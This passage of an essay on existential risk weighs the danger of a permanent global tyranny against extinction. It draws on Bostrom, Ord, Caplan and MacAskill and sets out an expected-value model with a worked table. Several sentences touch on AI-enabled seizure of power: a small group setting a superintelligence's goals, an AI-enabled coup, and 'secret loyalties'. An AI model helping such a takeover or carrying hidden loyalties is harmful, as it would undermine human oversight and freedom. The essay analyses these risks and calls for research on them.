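Thiel says he ranks the regime first because nobody worries about it, but Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks already contained two versions of it. He listed a misguided world government that stops technological progress under "crunches", in which humanity survives but never fulfils its potential. He imagined a religious or ecological movement that came to dominate the world and used surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, which is close to the green tyranny that Thiel described to Douthat. He listed a repressive totalitarian global regime under "shrieks", in which people achieve only a narrow part of what advanced technology makes possible. A small group might create such a regime by choosing the goals of the first superintelligence, an early account of the seizure route.

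In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divided permanent dystopias into three kinds, according to who wants them. Almost nobody wants an undesired dystopia, but competition or some other pressure stops people from changing it. A small group imposes an enforced dystopia on everyone else. Most people approve of a desired dystopia, perhaps because they share a mistaken ideology or have permanently renounced further technology. Ord counts all three as existential catastrophes. The regime Thiel fears would begin as the desired kind, with a frightened public asking for "peace and safety", and become the enforced kind when people changed their minds and found they could not leave.

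Caplan anticipated Thiel's mechanism in his chapter, which describes a future in which "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government" and names green totalitarianism as one example. He repeated the warning that year on the economics site Econlib (2008). Bostrom co-edited the book in which the chapter appeared. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, draws on both Caplan and Ord in its guide *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Much of the work on permanent tyranny therefore comes from the circles that Thiel accuses of ignoring it.

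Thiel would be right to say that there is little work on this. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post on how lock-in might happen, calls the danger of an AI-enabled coup "highly neglected", because the detailed account of it is new and researchers have done little empirical work. Governments negotiate about nuclear weapons and test AI models for dangerous abilities, but none has an office that studies how a world regime might become permanent. This supports a modest version of Thiel's complaint and is a reason for more research into secret loyalties and limits on emergency powers. It does not support ranking tyranny above extinction, which requires some estimate of how likely and how bad each is.

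### Weighing the regime against extinction

A simple model shows what such an estimate would involve. Give a good long-run future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, and let r be the value of a permanent world regime. If r is 0, the regime is exactly as bad as extinction. If r is 0.5, it is halfway between extinction and a good future, and if r is negative, it would be better for humanity to die out. Treat the three outcomes as the only possibilities. Then

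expected value = 1 − E − R + rR

where E is the probability of extinction and R the probability of the regime. Central control over technology is worth its risk only if

fall in E > rise in R × (1 − r)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that control would reduce the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 4 per cent but raise the risk of a permanent regime from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. The fall is 6 percentage points and the rise is 5, so control is worthwhile only if 6 > 5 × (1 − r), which means r must be above −0.2.

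| Value of the regime (r) | Expected value without control | Expected value with control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.895 | 0.930 |
| 0 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| −0.2 | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| −1 | 0.880 | 0.840 |

With these numbers, someone who thinks the regime would be exactly as bad as extinction should still accept control, though only just, while someone who thinks it would be much worse should refuse.

Caplan suspects that an eternity of totalitarian rule could be worse than extinction, even though three-quarters of Cambodia's population were still alive after three years of the Khmer Rouge, the totalitarian regime with the highest death rate. MacAskill adds that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than most to be sadists or psychopaths, and some of them might torture their enemies for pleasure with nobody to stop them. But Caplan allows that a regime with docile subjects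 would need little terror. Life under it might resemble Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content.

The value of r also depends on how much weight one gives to future lives. A stagnant world state might give billions of people tolerable lives for thousands of years. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would think that vastly better than an extinction that killed them all, and would put r well above 0. Someone who thinks, as Bostrom does, about the enormous number of good lives that future technology could make possible would see both outcomes as the loss of nearly everything, and would put r close to 0 even if the regime's citizens were fairly happy. People who expect the same kind of regime can therefore disagree about whether to risk it.

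The model leaves out regimes that end. If half of them eventually collapsed and a good future followed, the average value of entering one would be 0.5 + 0.5r, and with the same probabilities control would be worthwhile for any r above −1.4. This calculation treats the suffering of the people who lived under the regime as negligible beside the long future, which many readers will find hard to accept. Even so, the case for control depends heavily on whether the regime would be permanent.

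It also leaves out the possibility, which Thiel warned about, that a regime might fail to prevent extinction. Caplan's history gives Thiel some support, since Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, but Caplan also notes that totalitarian states can be very effective against dangers they take seriously. If the controllers had a one-in-three chance of achieving nothing, the expected fall in extinction risk would be 4 points instead of 6. Control would then be worthwhile only if r were above 0.2, which means the regime would have to be clearly better than extinction.

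The value of extinction may not be exactly 0 either. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if humans did not. If such successors were as good as we are, extinction might lose only a quarter of the value of the future, while a permanent human regime that spread through space could lose nearly all of it by leaving no room for them. With the same illustrative probabilities, control would be worthwhile only if r were above 0.7. This argument is very speculative, and it does not make extinction any less bad for people alive today, but it is probably the best argument that a permanent regime would be worse than extinction.

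The rise in regime risk is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what "control" means. On Caplan's figures of 0.1 per cent and 25 per cent, merging every country into one would add about 25 points. If r were 0, no plausible fall in extinction risk from 10 per cent could justify that. A treaty that left nearly two hundred governments in place and let inspectors count chips would presumably add far less. Refusing control also carries a risk of tyranny. If unrestricted development gave a company or a president a 4 per cent chance of seizing the world permanently, raising the total to 6 per cent would add only 2 points, and control would be worth it unless the regime were more than twice as bad as a good future is good.
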